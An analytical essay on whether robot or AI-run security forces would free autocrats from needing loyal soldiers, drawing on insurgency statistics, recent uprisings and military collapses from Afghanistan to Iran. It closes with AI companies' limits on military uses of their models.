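Tens of thousands of Afghan soldiers had died over the years, and Sadat's old corps in Helmand kept fighting for two days after Ghani had fled, so it would be unfair to call the soldiers cowards. The collapse was also not inevitable once the foreigners left. When Soviet troops withdrew in 1989, the government they had supported survived about three years, while Moscow went on paying for it. Thomas Barfield, an expert on Afghanistan at Boston University, gives much of the credit to its president, Mohammed Najibullah.

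Ghani made things worse because he feared a coup, so he kept changing his commanders and favoured men from his own ethnic group and sometimes his own tribe. According to Sadat, the first corps commander to surrender, with all his equipment, was a man Ghani had chosen for his family connections. In 2020 Ghani's national security adviser replaced about 100 district police chiefs, often with young soldiers who knew nobody in the district. Some of them soon made their own deals with the Taliban.

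### What an automated army would have changed

Both sides of the argument can cite the Afghan army's collapse. Sceptics point out that an army with aircraft, armoured vehicles and fingerprint scanners lost to men on motorbikes, and that the equipment could not make anyone want to defend the government. Their opponents reply that it was the soldiers who failed, and that robot guards would not have the same weaknesses. Elders could not put pressure on a robot through its family, and it would not give up because it suspected that nearby units had made a deal.

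If machines had fully replaced the army, the opponents would be right about the surrenders. Ghani would not have needed to choose commanders by tribe, and cheap robots could have held the checkpoints in greater numbers than his soldiers ever did. Corruption would have taken other forms. A former deputy national security adviser said that corps commanders regularly sold vehicles and fuel, then reported the vehicles destroyed and the fuel burned. They could have done the same with robots.

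The Afghan case is less encouraging for a government limited to the technology of 2021 or 2026. The air force was the government's most advanced service, and it stopped working for lack of a few hundred mechanics. On 14 August a squadron commander arrived in Kabul with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots, ready to defend the city. The next day Ghani left the country, and anyone who could fly an aircraft flew it to Tajikistan or Uzbekistan. An army that relies on machines that still need crews has fewer people who can desert, but each desertion does more damage, and the deserter may take the machine too.

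Even a fully automated force could have stopped working if its supplier had withdrawn. The Afghan government could not have built its own robots, so it would have depended on American spare parts, software and satellites, and an agreement to withdraw the contractors could have ended that supply too. Governments that can make their own weapons would not have this weakness, but most governments buy theirs abroad.

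More obedient forces would not have improved the government's orders either. By 2021 Ghani ran the war with two close advisers. None of the three had military experience, and officials kept bad news from Ghani because it made him angry. His national security adviser telephoned unit commanders directly with instructions. Some commanders ignored orders from Kabul that made no sense given local conditions. Machines might have carried out those orders, and they would have attacked whomever Sherzai named as readily as the foreign troops did.

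Cheaper and safer weapons probably would not have persuaded the Americans to stay. By early 2021 they had fewer troops in Afghanistan than at any time since 2001, and a group of experts had told Congress that keeping a few thousand there was an inexpensive precaution. The generals wanted the troops to stay, but two presidents from opposing parties decided to leave. Until about four months before it fell, Ghani's government had counted on the Americans to stay.

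## How governments fare against rebels in their own country

A government facing an uprising by its own citizens can't withdraw, and it usually knows the country far better than a foreign army does, so the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan may be a poor guide to how it would fare. Researchers have looked for better evidence by listing insurgencies of every kind and counting who won.

### What the counts show

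Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, compiled one of the longest lists of insurgencies, covering 286 between 1800 and 2005. They included a war only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, each side suffered at least 100 casualties, and the rebels fought as guerrillas. They counted a government as winning if it destroyed the rebels' organisation or ended the war without political concessions, drawing if it granted some of the rebels' demands, and losing if it granted nearly all of them. Before the First World War, great powers won 81 percent of these wars and other states 80 percent. After it, the figures were 40 and 33 percent.

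*How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki 2010), a RAND study for the US Marine Corps, covered 89 insurgencies, nearly all since 1945. Of the 73 that had ended by 2006, when RAND collected the data, governments had won 28 and lost 26, and the other 19 had mixed outcomes in which neither side got all it wanted. This 38 percent win rate is close to Lyall and Wilson's for the same era, but the two lists share many wars, so they aren't independent evidence. The median insurgency lasted about ten years. Governments did slightly better the longer a war went on, which doesn't fit the popular idea that guerrillas win simply by surviving.

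Neither study gives a separate win rate for home governments. The nearest thing is Connable and Libicki's breakdown by what the rebels wanted:

| Rebels' aim | Governments won | Rebels won |
|---|---|---|
| Secession or autonomy | 13 | 6 |
| Overthrowing the government | 5 | 7 |
| A Marxist state | 7 | 5 |
| An Islamist state | 2 | 1 |
| Independence or majority rule | 1 | 8 |

(The last column adds up to 27, one more than the study's own total.)

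The bottom row consists mostly of colonies and white-minority regimes, which lost almost every time. Without it, governments won 27 and lost 19. They did best against secessionists. Against rebels who wanted to take over the whole country, for whatever purpose, they won 14 and lost 13. Some of these governments, such as South Vietnam's, had a foreign army fighting beside them, so even these figures don't measure how home governments fare on their own.

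Unpopular governments did much worse. Excluding wars over secession, governments that the researchers rated as unpopular won 4 wars, lost 17 and had mixed outcomes in 4. The true difference may be smaller, because some of these were colonial governments and the researchers already knew who had won when they rated popularity. Even so, the record is discouraging for an unpopular government facing a nationwide insurgency.

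Connable and Libicki also combined their factors into a single score and applied it to the 16 insurgencies still going on at the time. The score, which they called suggestive rather than definitive, pointed to 14 government victories, two mixed outcomes and no defeats. Sri Lanka's government did go on to win, but Afghanistan's, which was also on the list, fell to the Taliban in 2021.

### Revolts that never reach the lists

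All these figures leave out revolts that governments crushed early. A plot that police break up before the conspirators recruit anyone doesn't reach the threshold of 1,000 deaths, and a protest that soldiers clear in one night usually doesn't either. In June 1989 the Chinese army killed hundreds of protesters in Beijing, possibly thousands, but far too few soldiers died for either study to count it as an insurgency.

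Lyall and Wilson acknowledge that their count for the nineteenth century is surely too low, especially where governments destroyed rebel groups completely. Connable and Libicki acknowledge that many movements die before they reach the threshold, which may skew the results. They also dropped 51 conflicts from the older list they started with, considering many of them closer to riots, coups or spontaneous insurrections. Almost half of the 51 lasted less than two years.

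Several of the dropped conflicts were victories for home governments. The Soviet Union defeated partisans in Ukraine and the Baltic states after the Second World War, India defeated the Sikh militants in Punjab, and Sri Lanka put down two revolts by a Marxist movement called the JVP. But the 51 dropped conflicts also include the revolution that overthrew the Shah of Iran in 1979, so the lists miss some quick defeats for governments as well as quick victories.

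The quick victories are probably far more common, though nobody has a reliable count. Suppose that for each of the 73 finished insurgencies, a government crushed one other revolt before it grew. Governments would then have won 101 of 146 conflicts, or 69 percent, instead of 38 percent. With three such revolts for each insurgency, they would have won 85 percent.

This weakens the sceptics' argument from history more than any particular win rate does. If AI surveillance works, it should help most in the first weeks, when a movement consists of a few organisers and their friends. The rebels in the long wars that sceptics cite had all survived that stage. Although those wars are good evidence about how established insurgencies fare, they offer little evidence about how many would become established in a country where the police have much better information.

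### Who can go home

The usual explanation for why strong countries lose to weak insurgents abroad is that the two sides have unequal stakes. The political scientist Andrew Mack made this argument in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975). Insurgents are fighting for their homeland and perhaps for their lives. The foreign power has much less to lose, since the insurgents can't invade it, and as casualties and spending rise, its politicians and voters begin to argue about whether to continue. The insurgents can win by holding out until those who favor leaving prevail.

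Gil Merom argues in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) that winning such wars often requires more brutality and more casualties than a democracy's educated, voting citizens will accept. An autocrat can ignore their objections. If Merom is right, the governments most likely to turn AI on their own people also have the fewest political limits on how they use it.

The evidence for Mack's argument is fairly good. In Lyall and Wilson's data for 1918 to 2005, foreign occupiers were an estimated 59 percent less likely to win than other governments, after allowing for terrain, distance, outside help for the rebels and several other factors. Occupiers had no such disadvantage before 1918, when nationalism had not yet spread to most of the places that empires were conquering. The direction of this estimate is more reliable than its size, because some of the study's other margins of error include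 falls in probability of more than 100 percent, which are impossible.

RAND's later study, *Paths to Victory*, seems to contradict Lyall and Wilson's. It covers all 71 insurgencies that RAND counted as ending between 1944 and 2010. Christopher Paul, its lead author, summarised the results in The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013). Foreign troops fought for the government in 28 of the wars, and the government won 14 of those, about the same rate as for governments that fought alone. The two studies probably measure different things. Lyall and Wilson's category covers powers that ruled or occupied another country, including the colonial empires. Paul's covers local governments that had foreign help, which may rescue some governments while making others dependent on it. Neither study suggests that a home government does worse when it fights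 alone.

Merom's theory has less support. Lyall and Wilson found that more democratic governments did worse after 1945, but the effect disappeared when they compared stable democracies with all other governments. Yuri Zhukov studied almost 200 insurgencies since 1804 and found that democracies were more likely to succeed. So it isn't clear that ruthless governments have an advantage, even though they have more options.

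In Connable and Libicki's table, governments do better against secessionists, who want only part of the country, than against rebels who threaten to overthrow them. This is another problem for the theory's account of wars at home, because if high stakes won wars, the order would be reversed. High stakes give a ruler a reason to keep fighting, but they don't supply the means to do it. Governments probably do better against secessionists because secessionists have to fight the rest of a much larger country, while a movement that can threaten the capital usually faces a government that is already weak or hated.

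A government can also stop regarding a territory as part of its own country. France treated Algeria as part of France, and about a million European settlers lived there, yet it gave Algeria up in 1962 because most French people decided they didn't need to keep it. A ruler can't give up his whole country in the same way, though he can give up a province.

### Armies with more machines

Lyall and Wilson think governments began to lose more often after the First World War because their armies acquired vehicles. Earlier armies got most of their supplies from the people around them, by paying, requisitioning or looting. They were often brutal, but soldiers who dealt with villagers every day learned their languages and their quarrels, and found out who might help. A motorised army needs fuel and spare parts that villages can't provide. It lives on large bases, uses many of its soldiers to run and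 repair the vehicles, and sees the population mainly from the road. It therefore learns little about the people, which Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation", and has more trouble telling rebels from civilians.

The study measured how mechanised each army was by dividing its number of soldiers by its number of armoured vehicles in the year before the war. In wars since 1918, the most mechanised quarter of armies was an estimated 50 percent less likely to win than the least mechanised quarter, with a margin of error from 7 to 89 percent. The estimate allows for whether the government was an occupier, so the pattern isn't just a result of rich countries fighting abroad. The study also found that since 1945 governments had won 4 of the 32 wars in which they used more than 25 helicopters, compared with 41 of the other 103. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a government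 is more likely to send helicopters to a war that is already going badly.

Statistics like these can't show whether a lack of information was the cause, so Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division was the most heavily mechanised unit in the US Army, with one armoured vehicle for every ten soldiers. The 101st Air Assault Division had one vehicle, usually an unarmoured Humvee, for every 68.

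The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The force built around the 4th averaged 169, mostly in vehicles, although it had 75 percent more soldiers. An officer from the 101st said that soldiers driving at 20 to 30 miles an hour couldn't make contact with anyone. Tips from local people to the 101st rose from none in May 2003 to about 370 a week in January 2004. The 101st arrested 11 people a day, while the 4th arrested 33. Army inspectors reported that the 4th was detaining whole villages because its soldiers couldn't tell who mattered. The 101st faced about five attacks a day. American divisions averaged about 25, and the 4th had the highest known rate.

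The 101st did this with about 3 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants (20,000 for 6.4 million people), compared with about 10 per 1,000 in the 4th's area. But it lost 84 soldiers while the 4th lost 34, since men on foot are easier to kill.

Lyall and Wilson rightly call the comparison suggestive, not definitive. The 4th had to control Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, while many people in the 101st's area were Kurds, who were mostly friendly to the Americans. The 101st also had more helicopters than the 4th, which weakens the case for treating helicopters as a sign of the problem. The 101st's success didn't last. In November 2004, months after the division had gone home, insurgents overran most of the police stations in Mosul, the largest city in its area.

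Paul's later findings suggest that heavy weapons have a use that Lyall and Wilson's method can't detect. In his 71 cases, governments won only when their forces were strong enough to make the rebels stop fighting openly and fight as guerrillas. Lyall and Wilson counted only wars in which the rebels were already guerrillas. A government whose tanks kept rebels from capturing the capital in the first month might appear in their data only for the slow, frustrating war that followed.

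Paul also identified three things present in every government victory and never present together in a defeat: a force that could adapt, a government and army committed to winning, and success in cutting the rebels' supplies of money, fighters and weapons. He found that the quality of the force mattered more than its size. These conditions are useful, but it is easy to judge an army committed when we already know it won.

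The implications of the mechanisation finding for AI depend on how a government gets its information. On Lyall and Wilson's theory, an army of robots that patrolled from the road and lived in a depot should do very badly, because vehicles harmed armies by separating them from the people who gave them information. Lyall and Wilson wrote in 2009 that no technological shortcut could replace what soldiers learned on foot. A home government with cameras in the streets and access to everyone's phone records might have such a shortcut, and could then use fewer soldiers without losing information. Otherwise, more machines would probably make things worse, as they did in Tikrit.

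### Whether coercion works at home

Home governments have fought some of the harshest campaigns of recent decades. A regime fighting for survival may see little reason to hold back. Hazelton's theory that coercion and deals with rival elites defeat insurgents seems to fit these governments.

In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008*, RAND researchers Paul, Clarke and Grill (2012) reached a different conclusion, that "repression wins phases, but usually not cases". A government that kills and imprisons enough people may get a few quiet years before the war resumes. Evidence from Iraq also counts against brutality, since insurgent attacks there rose after foreign troops killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed them.

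Hazelton could fairly reply that repression is only part of her strategy, and that a government which terrorises civilians without cutting off supplies or winning over any local leaders isn't following it. The selection problem also affects the RAND result especially badly. If repression works at once, there is no insurgency to study, so a list of insurgencies consists largely of places where repression failed at first or came too late. The three campaigns below were all fought after an insurgency had already taken hold.

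### Chechnya

Russia fought two wars in Chechnya, a republic of about a million people in the Caucasus that had declared independence. It lost the first, from 1994 to 1996, and withdrew. It invaded again in 1999, flattened much of the capital, Grozny, and declared its operation over in 2009.

Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, used the second Chechen war to test the usual view that attacking civilians creates more rebels. Under a practice called harassment and interdiction, Russian gunners shelled at random times and for varying periods, without any sign that rebels were present. The study, as quoted by the political science site Good Authority, attributes 29 percent of the shelling from Russia's main base to drunk soldiers. If the shells hit villages at random, the villages that escaped show what would have happened without the shelling. Lyall paired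 shelled villages with similar ones that had escaped and compared how rebel attacks changed. Between 2000 and 2005, attacks from shelled villages fell by 24 percent relative to the others.

The study of Russian shelling is the best evidence that indiscriminate violence can reduce rebel attacks, and it conflicts with the findings on American bombing in Vietnam. Its conclusion depends on the shelling having been close to random. Duck of Minerva's *The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency* (2009) questions whether it was, and criticises the study for lacking a theory of why shelling would work. The method could also miss revenge attacks made elsewhere. A man whose family had died in a barrage had good reason to attack the Russians far from his village, so that they would not shell his neighbours in response.

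Russia shelled Chechnya heavily in both wars but won only the second, so shelling alone doesn't explain its victory. In the second war it handed much of the fighting to Chechens, led first by Akhmad Kadyrov, a former rebel, and then, after Akhmad was assassinated, by his son Ramzan. Their militias took in many other former rebels, who knew which families had sons fighting in the mountains, and they punished those families. Moscow paid to rebuild Grozny and let the Kadyrovs run the republic more or less as they liked. All this closely fits Hazelton's argument.

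Russia also had a great advantage in numbers, with roughly 80,000 troops in Chechnya in 2000. That was about 80 for every 1,000 inhabitants, four times the usual benchmark. A large country can concentrate troops like this in a small region, but the same ratio across all of Russia would have required more than 11 million troops.

### Sri Lanka

The Tamil Tigers fought for a separate state in the north and east of Sri Lanka from the 1970s, and by the early 2000s they had courts, a police force, a small navy and a few light aircraft. In 2006 Connable and Libicki's colleagues recorded the war as unfinished. By 2009 the government had killed almost all of the Tigers' leaders, including the founder, Velupillai Prabhakaran, and the group no longer existed as a fighting force.

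Several things had changed. In 2004 Prabhakaran's commander in the east, known as Karuna, broke away with thousands of fighters and later sided with the government. The navy sank the ships that brought the Tigers their weapons, and the army recruited tens of thousands of men. In early 2009 the army trapped the remaining Tigers, along with some 300,000 Tamil civilians, on a shrinking strip of coast and shelled the strip, including areas it had told civilians were safe. The Tigers shot people who tried to leave. A United Nations panel later reported that as many as 40,000 civilians may have died.

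No Tamil insurgency has followed, so in this case repression won more than a phase of the conflict. But the Tigers had become easier to find than most insurgents because they held towns and defended front lines. Connable and Libicki cite them among the rebels who grew overconfident and exposed themselves to conventional defeat. The Tigers' goal of secession also limited their support to a minority, and the Sinhalese majority mostly backed the war.

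Gotabaya Rajapaksa, who had directed it as defence secretary, became president in 2019. In July 2022, after the economy collapsed, unarmed crowds in the capital that included many of those Sinhalese took over his official residence. He fled the country, even though he had one of the most experienced counterinsurgency armies in the world.

### Syria

In 1982 Syrian President Hafez al-Assad's forces ended an Islamist revolt by destroying much of the city of Hama and killing thousands of people, by some estimates tens of thousands. Syria had no other major uprising for almost 30 years.

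His son Bashar tried something similar in 2011, when protests began in the southern city of Deraa, but they spread to dozens of towns before his forces could crush them. Soldiers shot protesters, some soldiers deserted and took up arms, and by 2013 the government had lost control of much of the country. It had plenty of aircraft and artillery but too few troops it could trust. It besieged districts it couldn't hold or bombed them, often with barrels of explosives that crews pushed out of helicopters. About half the population fled their homes.

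None of this would have been enough without foreign help. Fighters from the Lebanese group Hezbollah and militias organised by Iran made up for some of the missing infantry. In July 2015 Assad admitted publicly that the army was short of men and had given up some areas to hold others. Russia began bombing his opponents that September. The government took back eastern Aleppo in 2016, and by 2020 it held about two-thirds of the country. A list of insurgencies compiled that year could reasonably have counted Syria as a government victory.

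Assad had not fully defeated the rebels, because many of them had a sanctuary in the north-western province of Idlib. There, protected by Turkish troops, an Islamist group called Hayat Tahrir al-Sham ran a small state and trained an army. Assad made few concessions. His economy had collapsed, and a conscript's pay barely bought food. By late 2024 Russia was occupied with its war in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah.

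On 27 November the rebels began an offensive towards Aleppo, and they took the city within days. Government units further south left their positions, often without a fight, and soldiers threw away their uniforms along the roads. On 4 December Assad ordered a 50 percent pay rise for career soldiers. By 8 December the rebels were in Damascus and Assad was on his way to Moscow.

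## Whether rulers would still need soldiers who obey

Syrian soldiers fought for Assad for more than a decade, and he fell less than two weeks after they stopped. An army of obedient machines would take away a population's best chance of overthrowing its ruler if uprisings usually succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot, but it would matter much less if rulers seldom fall that way.

### What the data on defection show

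*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) is the best-known attempt to measure this. It lists 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or secede, and labels each as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent. A campaign counts as a success if it reached its goal within two years of ending and clearly contributed to the result. The paper records a defection only when security forces failed on a large scale to carry out orders, so ordinary desertion doesn't count.

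Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Among the nonviolent campaigns, the odds of success were 46 times as high for those with defections. Suppose that without defections one campaign succeeds for every two that fail, a success rate of 33 percent. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives 23 successes for every failure, or 96 percent. The effect is very large, though its exact size is uncertain because the estimate comes from only 94 campaigns. E-International Relations' *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a review of the book that followed, reports that defections raised the probability of success by 60 percent.

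Defections had no significant effect on violent campaigns. This is surprising after Kabul and Damascus, but both cities fell long after the data end.

The figure of 46 probably overstates the effect of defection. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design can't establish causality, since it ignores the order of events. They counted defections at any point up to the end of a campaign, and if soldiers want to end up on the winning side, as Singh argues, many will defect because the ruler is already losing. Also, only about 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns involved large-scale defections. In the rest, the ruler gave way while the security forces were still mostly obeying, perhaps because officials or other civilians had withdrawn their support, which Stephan and Chenoweth suggest happened in many of the European revolutions of 1989. Robot soldiers wouldn't stop a government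 from falling this way.

Recent studies have seriously challenged the broader claim that nonviolence works better than violence, which Chenoweth and Stephan's book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) made famous. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the book's main models and found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the result. Such campaigns are easy to miss because a peaceful movement that fails early attracts little attention. One critic found 13 South American campaigns missing from the data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, conclude that the book also misreported some results in ways that favoured its argument. Chenoweth posted an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026.

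These critics dispute the advantage of nonviolence, not the link between defection and success. Adding the missing campaigns to the data might even strengthen that link. If loyal police crushed most of those campaigns, the data would contain more cases in which the forces obeyed and the protesters lost.

Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) found in *Disaggregating Defection* that nonviolent campaigns make soldiers more likely to defect by shirking, criticising the government or withdrawing their support, while desertion and changing sides are more common in violent campaigns. An earlier brief, *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård 2016), treats doing nothing as a full form of defection. This is the easiest form for a frightened conscript, who can pretend not to hear an order without declaring himself a rebel, but a machine that works properly would not ignore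 the order.

### Why rulers come to depend on their soldiers

A ruler can't make the army more obedient just by giving it more guns. Svolik (2012) explains in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* that dictators normally leave repression to the police and specialised agencies, but these lack the people, equipment and training to suppress an uprising of tens of thousands. The ruler must then turn to soldiers as a last resort, and whatever enables them to defeat the opposition also enables them to overthrow the ruler.

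Tunisia's presidents dealt with this by keeping the army small and out of politics. This worked for decades, until the protests of 2010 and 2011 overwhelmed the police, the army chief refused to help, and President Ben Ali fled. Cuba's politicians, by contrast, relied on the army to keep order in the 1930s. In 1936 a new president criticised the military budget and vetoed a bill that would have given the army a bigger role in rural schools. Congress, fearing a coup, impeached him at the request of the army chief, Fulgencio Batista. Between these extremes, rulers and generals bargain, each testing how far the other will go. Svolik's *Contracting on Violence* (2013) develops this idea into a general theory of why armies intervene in politics.

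Relying on secret police instead of soldiers doesn't solve the problem. In *Preventive Repression* (2018), Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski argue that security agents can use their position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense or enrich themselves through corruption.

Svolik quotes David Hume, who wrote in 1741 that a tyrant might drive his subjects like beasts but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". An army of obedient machines would give a tyrant the first way to rule without having to persuade his guards.

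Until then, the usual solution is to choose guards who would lose everything if the ruler fell. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) argues that forces led by a ruler's relatives, clansmen or personal favourites are more likely to shoot protesters, because a new government would have no use for them. People who expect to be shot at are also less likely to protest. Nearly 60 percent of the dictatorships studied never faced a major nonviolent campaign. Such forces may be incompetent, but Chin and colleagues point out that incompetence matters less against an unarmed crowd than against an army. Saddam Hussein's Special Republican Guard, which his younger son led, defended him through repeated uprisings in the 1990s.

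This kind of loyalty can still fail. Svolik expected officers from Assad's Alawite minority to fight "tooth and nail" for the regime, and for years many did, but in December 2024 most of them stopped fighting and went home.

### Armies that refused and forces that fired

In four recent uprisings, soldiers settled the matter by refusing to save the government.

In April 2019 a huge crowd began a sit-in outside the army's headquarters in Khartoum, Sudan's capital. When security agents attacked the crowd, some soldiers fired back, and five days after the sit-in began the generals arrested President Omar al-Bashir. The Rapid Support Forces, a militia that Bashir had built up partly as a counterweight to the army, abandoned him too. The protesters did not get the civilian government they wanted, and in June the militia killed more than 100 of them at the same site.

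Bangladesh's government fell in August 2024, after weeks of student-led protests. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died, most of them shot by the security forces. The prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, wanted the army to enforce a curfew on 5 August, but the generals decided the night before that their troops would not fire on civilians. Hasina flew to India on the 5th. The army chief was related to her by marriage, but that did not secure the army's obedience.

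In Nepal, police shot dead 19 people on 8 September 2025 at protests against corruption and a ban on social media. The next day crowds burned the parliament while the army did little to stop them, and the prime minister resigned. The army took control of the streets that night and then helped negotiate an interim government. In Madagascar a month later, after protests over water and power cuts, an army unit called CAPSAT said it would not shoot demonstrators and joined them. The president fled, and CAPSAT's colonel took his place. CAPSAT runs the army's personnel, administrative and technical services, so the unit that brought down the government was not the army's best fighting force.

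The armies in these countries expected to outlast the ruler, and each had a lot of influence over what followed. This fits Svolik's account of soldiers who try to pick the right side. Such restraint is less comforting than the moral limits Amodei describes. In all four countries, police or militiamen had killed protesters before the soldiers refused.

Iran's forces did not refuse. Protests began in Tehran at the end of December 2025 and became a nationwide revolt against the Islamic Republic. The authorities shut down the internet in early January and killed protesters on a scale that is still in dispute:

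- The government's figure is 3,117 dead. According to The New Arab, it published 2,986 names and claimed that most were members of the security forces or innocent bystanders.
- Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) had documented at least 3,428 killings by 22 January, and warned that the real number was much higher.
- The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a group in the United States that checks deaths through a network inside Iran, had counted at least 7,002 by mid-February, as reported in Gulf News' *Death toll from Iran's crackdown on protests rises beyond 7,000, activists say* (2026). Shortly before, it had another 11,280 cases under investigation. If every one of those proved to be a further death, the total would be about 18,000.
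- Mai Sato, the UN's special rapporteur on Iran, spoke of more than 5,000 dead on 16 January, according to Amnesty International. Later that month she told Le Monde that reports she had received pointed to tens of thousands, as Euronews (2026) related.
- Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the government, published the highest figures, from 30,000 to more than 36,500. It attributed them to unnamed officials who described internal reports.

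The figure of 7,000 is a well-supported minimum. The figures above 30,000 could be right, but they rest on documents that nobody outside the government has been able to check.

Iran Human Rights attributes the killings to a single directive from the Supreme Leader, carried out mainly by the Revolutionary Guards, a force separate from the regular army that exists to protect the revolution. A protester told Amnesty International that Guards in the western town of Malekshahi fired on marchers from inside a base of the Basij, their volunteer militia. The roles of the police and the regular army are less clear. Radio Farda reported that a UN fact-finding mission later found that security forces had killed people in all 31 provinces. In September 2026 the mission concluded that the crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity (The National, *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity,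 UN mission says*, 2026). No large unit is known to have changed sides.

The killing stopped the street protests, at least for a time. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, so it is impossible to know whether the protests would otherwise have soon returned.

These five cases suggest that robots would make the most difference to rulers whose soldiers are least loyal, though many of those rulers couldn't build the robots themselves. Iran's rulers already had enough people willing to shoot in January 2026, so robots would have added little. Hasina's police were willing to shoot but her army wasn't, and a few thousand obedient robots might have kept her in power. Five cases can't show how often soldiers refuse, especially since four of them are famous because the soldiers refused.

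### Who remains when machines do the guarding

Unmanned weapons still need a lot of people. The US Air Force calculated in the early 2010s that it took about 168 people to keep one Predator drone on patrol around the clock. Most of them launched or repaired the aircraft, ran the communications or watched the video rather than flying it. Newer systems need fewer people to steer them, and in one demonstration a single operator controlled more than 200 autonomous drones, according to Vision of Humanity, a peace research institute's website. But a demonstration doesn't involve repairing the drones for a year or deciding who in a crowd is dangerous.

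Under the rule of 20 per 1,000, the country of 50 million would need a million soldiers and police. The estimate here generously assumes that robots could do all of their work. A robot that ran for 20 hours a day would put in about as many hours as four people, so the government would need about 250,000 robots. The supervisors would work human hours, as the guards did, so covering one robot's day would take about four of them. The government would need 100,000 supervisors if each watched ten robots at a time, or 10,000 if each watched 100.

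The number of other staff needed depends on how reliable the robots are. The table assumes one technician for every ten robots, which would be very good by the standards of military equipment. Its figures for the other jobs are rough guesses.

| Job | One person supervises 10 robots | One person supervises 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Technicians | 25,000 | 25,000 |
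| Transport, communications and software | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Commanders and analysts | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Total | 160,000 | 70,000 |

If each supervisor oversaw ten times as many robots, the number of supervisors would fall by 90 percent, but the total number of people needed would fall by only a little over half. If the robots broke down more often and needed one technician for every two machines, the same change would reduce the total from 260,000 to 170,000. These totals exclude workers at the factories and foreign suppliers.

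If each robot needs a human decision once an hour, someone supervising ten robots has six minutes for each decision, and someone supervising 100 has 36 seconds. At that speed the robots would be making most of the choices themselves, so a government that wanted fewer supervisors would have to trust its machines much more.

Even the larger total, 70,000, would be far easier to recruit than a million guards. A million is one in 50 of the whole population, including children, and a force that size is bound to contain many people with relatives in the crowd. A ruler from a minority that made up a tenth of the country would have to enlist one in five of his own people to fill it, but only one in 71 to fill a force of 70,000. Most rulers can staff only their guard units with trusted relatives and clansmen, but with enough robots they could staff the entire force that way.

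But the people who remained would each have more power. A supervisor with 100 robots would command the equivalent of a small infantry company, and 10,000 such supervisors are few enough to conspire. The ruler would again face the problem Svolik describes, with fewer people to bribe but more to fear from each of them. Technicians would be harder to select for loyalty because they need scarce skills, and they could refuse quietly by leaving equipment broken. Madagascar's president lost power to a unit that handled personnel and technical services, and the Afghan air force stopped working for lack of mechanics.

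On the other hand, none of these people would have to face the protesters. A policeman in the street can see people like his sister in the crowd and may fear being hurt, while a technician in a depot can tell herself that she only changes batteries. Automation would therefore probably reduce refusals by a larger proportion than it reduces staff, though nobody has tested this.

### Ground robots in 2026

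No government is close to having 250,000 robots that can police a town. Most military ground robots scout, clear mines or carry supplies, according to Vision of Humanity, which draws on an article by Andreas Urbanski, who has worked on AI at Google Cloud and on military hardware at Airbus. Some in Ukraine do fight. In 2025 a Ukrainian brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its flying drones and ground robots with no infantry present, though people were steering those machines from a distance.

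Humanoid robots are the obvious candidates for work in buildings designed for people. Chinese firms had close to 90 percent of the world market in 2025, but the two largest manufacturers each sold only a little over 5,000 machines, and American manufacturers together sold fewer than 500. Stanford University's AI Index found that AI-powered robots still failed at nine in ten everyday tasks. Searching a flat or arresting someone who resists is much harder than most household chores.

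Manufacturing of walking robots could expand quickly. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, and although most industrial robots are arms bolted to the floor, they use some of the same motors and sensors as walking robots. The software may take longer. If 250,000 robots worked all day and failed at one task in ten, they would make an enormous number of mistakes.

Governments don't need humanoid robots to disperse a crowd, and a remotely operated vehicle might be enough. But machines in 2026 cannot guard villages and checkpoints for years, and that work accounts for most of Quinlivan's million.

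Buying robots would also create a new dependence, because China makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets used in drone and robot motors and has tightened its export controls since 2025. A ruler might therefore need China's cooperation even if he no longer needed the support of his own generals.

### Machines that refuse

Robots would be less useful to a tyrant if developers built them to refuse the orders that a decent soldier would refuse. At least one AI company, Anthropic, has tried to build this into its models. In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request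 comes from Anthropic.

This applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document. The document also describes what the company is aiming for, and training doesn't always produce the intended behaviour. Even a model that behaved exactly as Anthropic intends would need accurate information about what was happening. The Iranian government claimed that most of the people it listed as dead were its own men or bystanders. A model that received all its information from that government might act as if it were defending a police station from terrorists.

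The larger difficulty is that a government may insist on a machine without such limits. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Amodei opposed the weapons mainly because he thought current models weren't reliable enough, and he didn't rule them out for the future. The department replied that it had no plans for either, and that a private contractor shouldn't decide what the armed forces may lawfully do.

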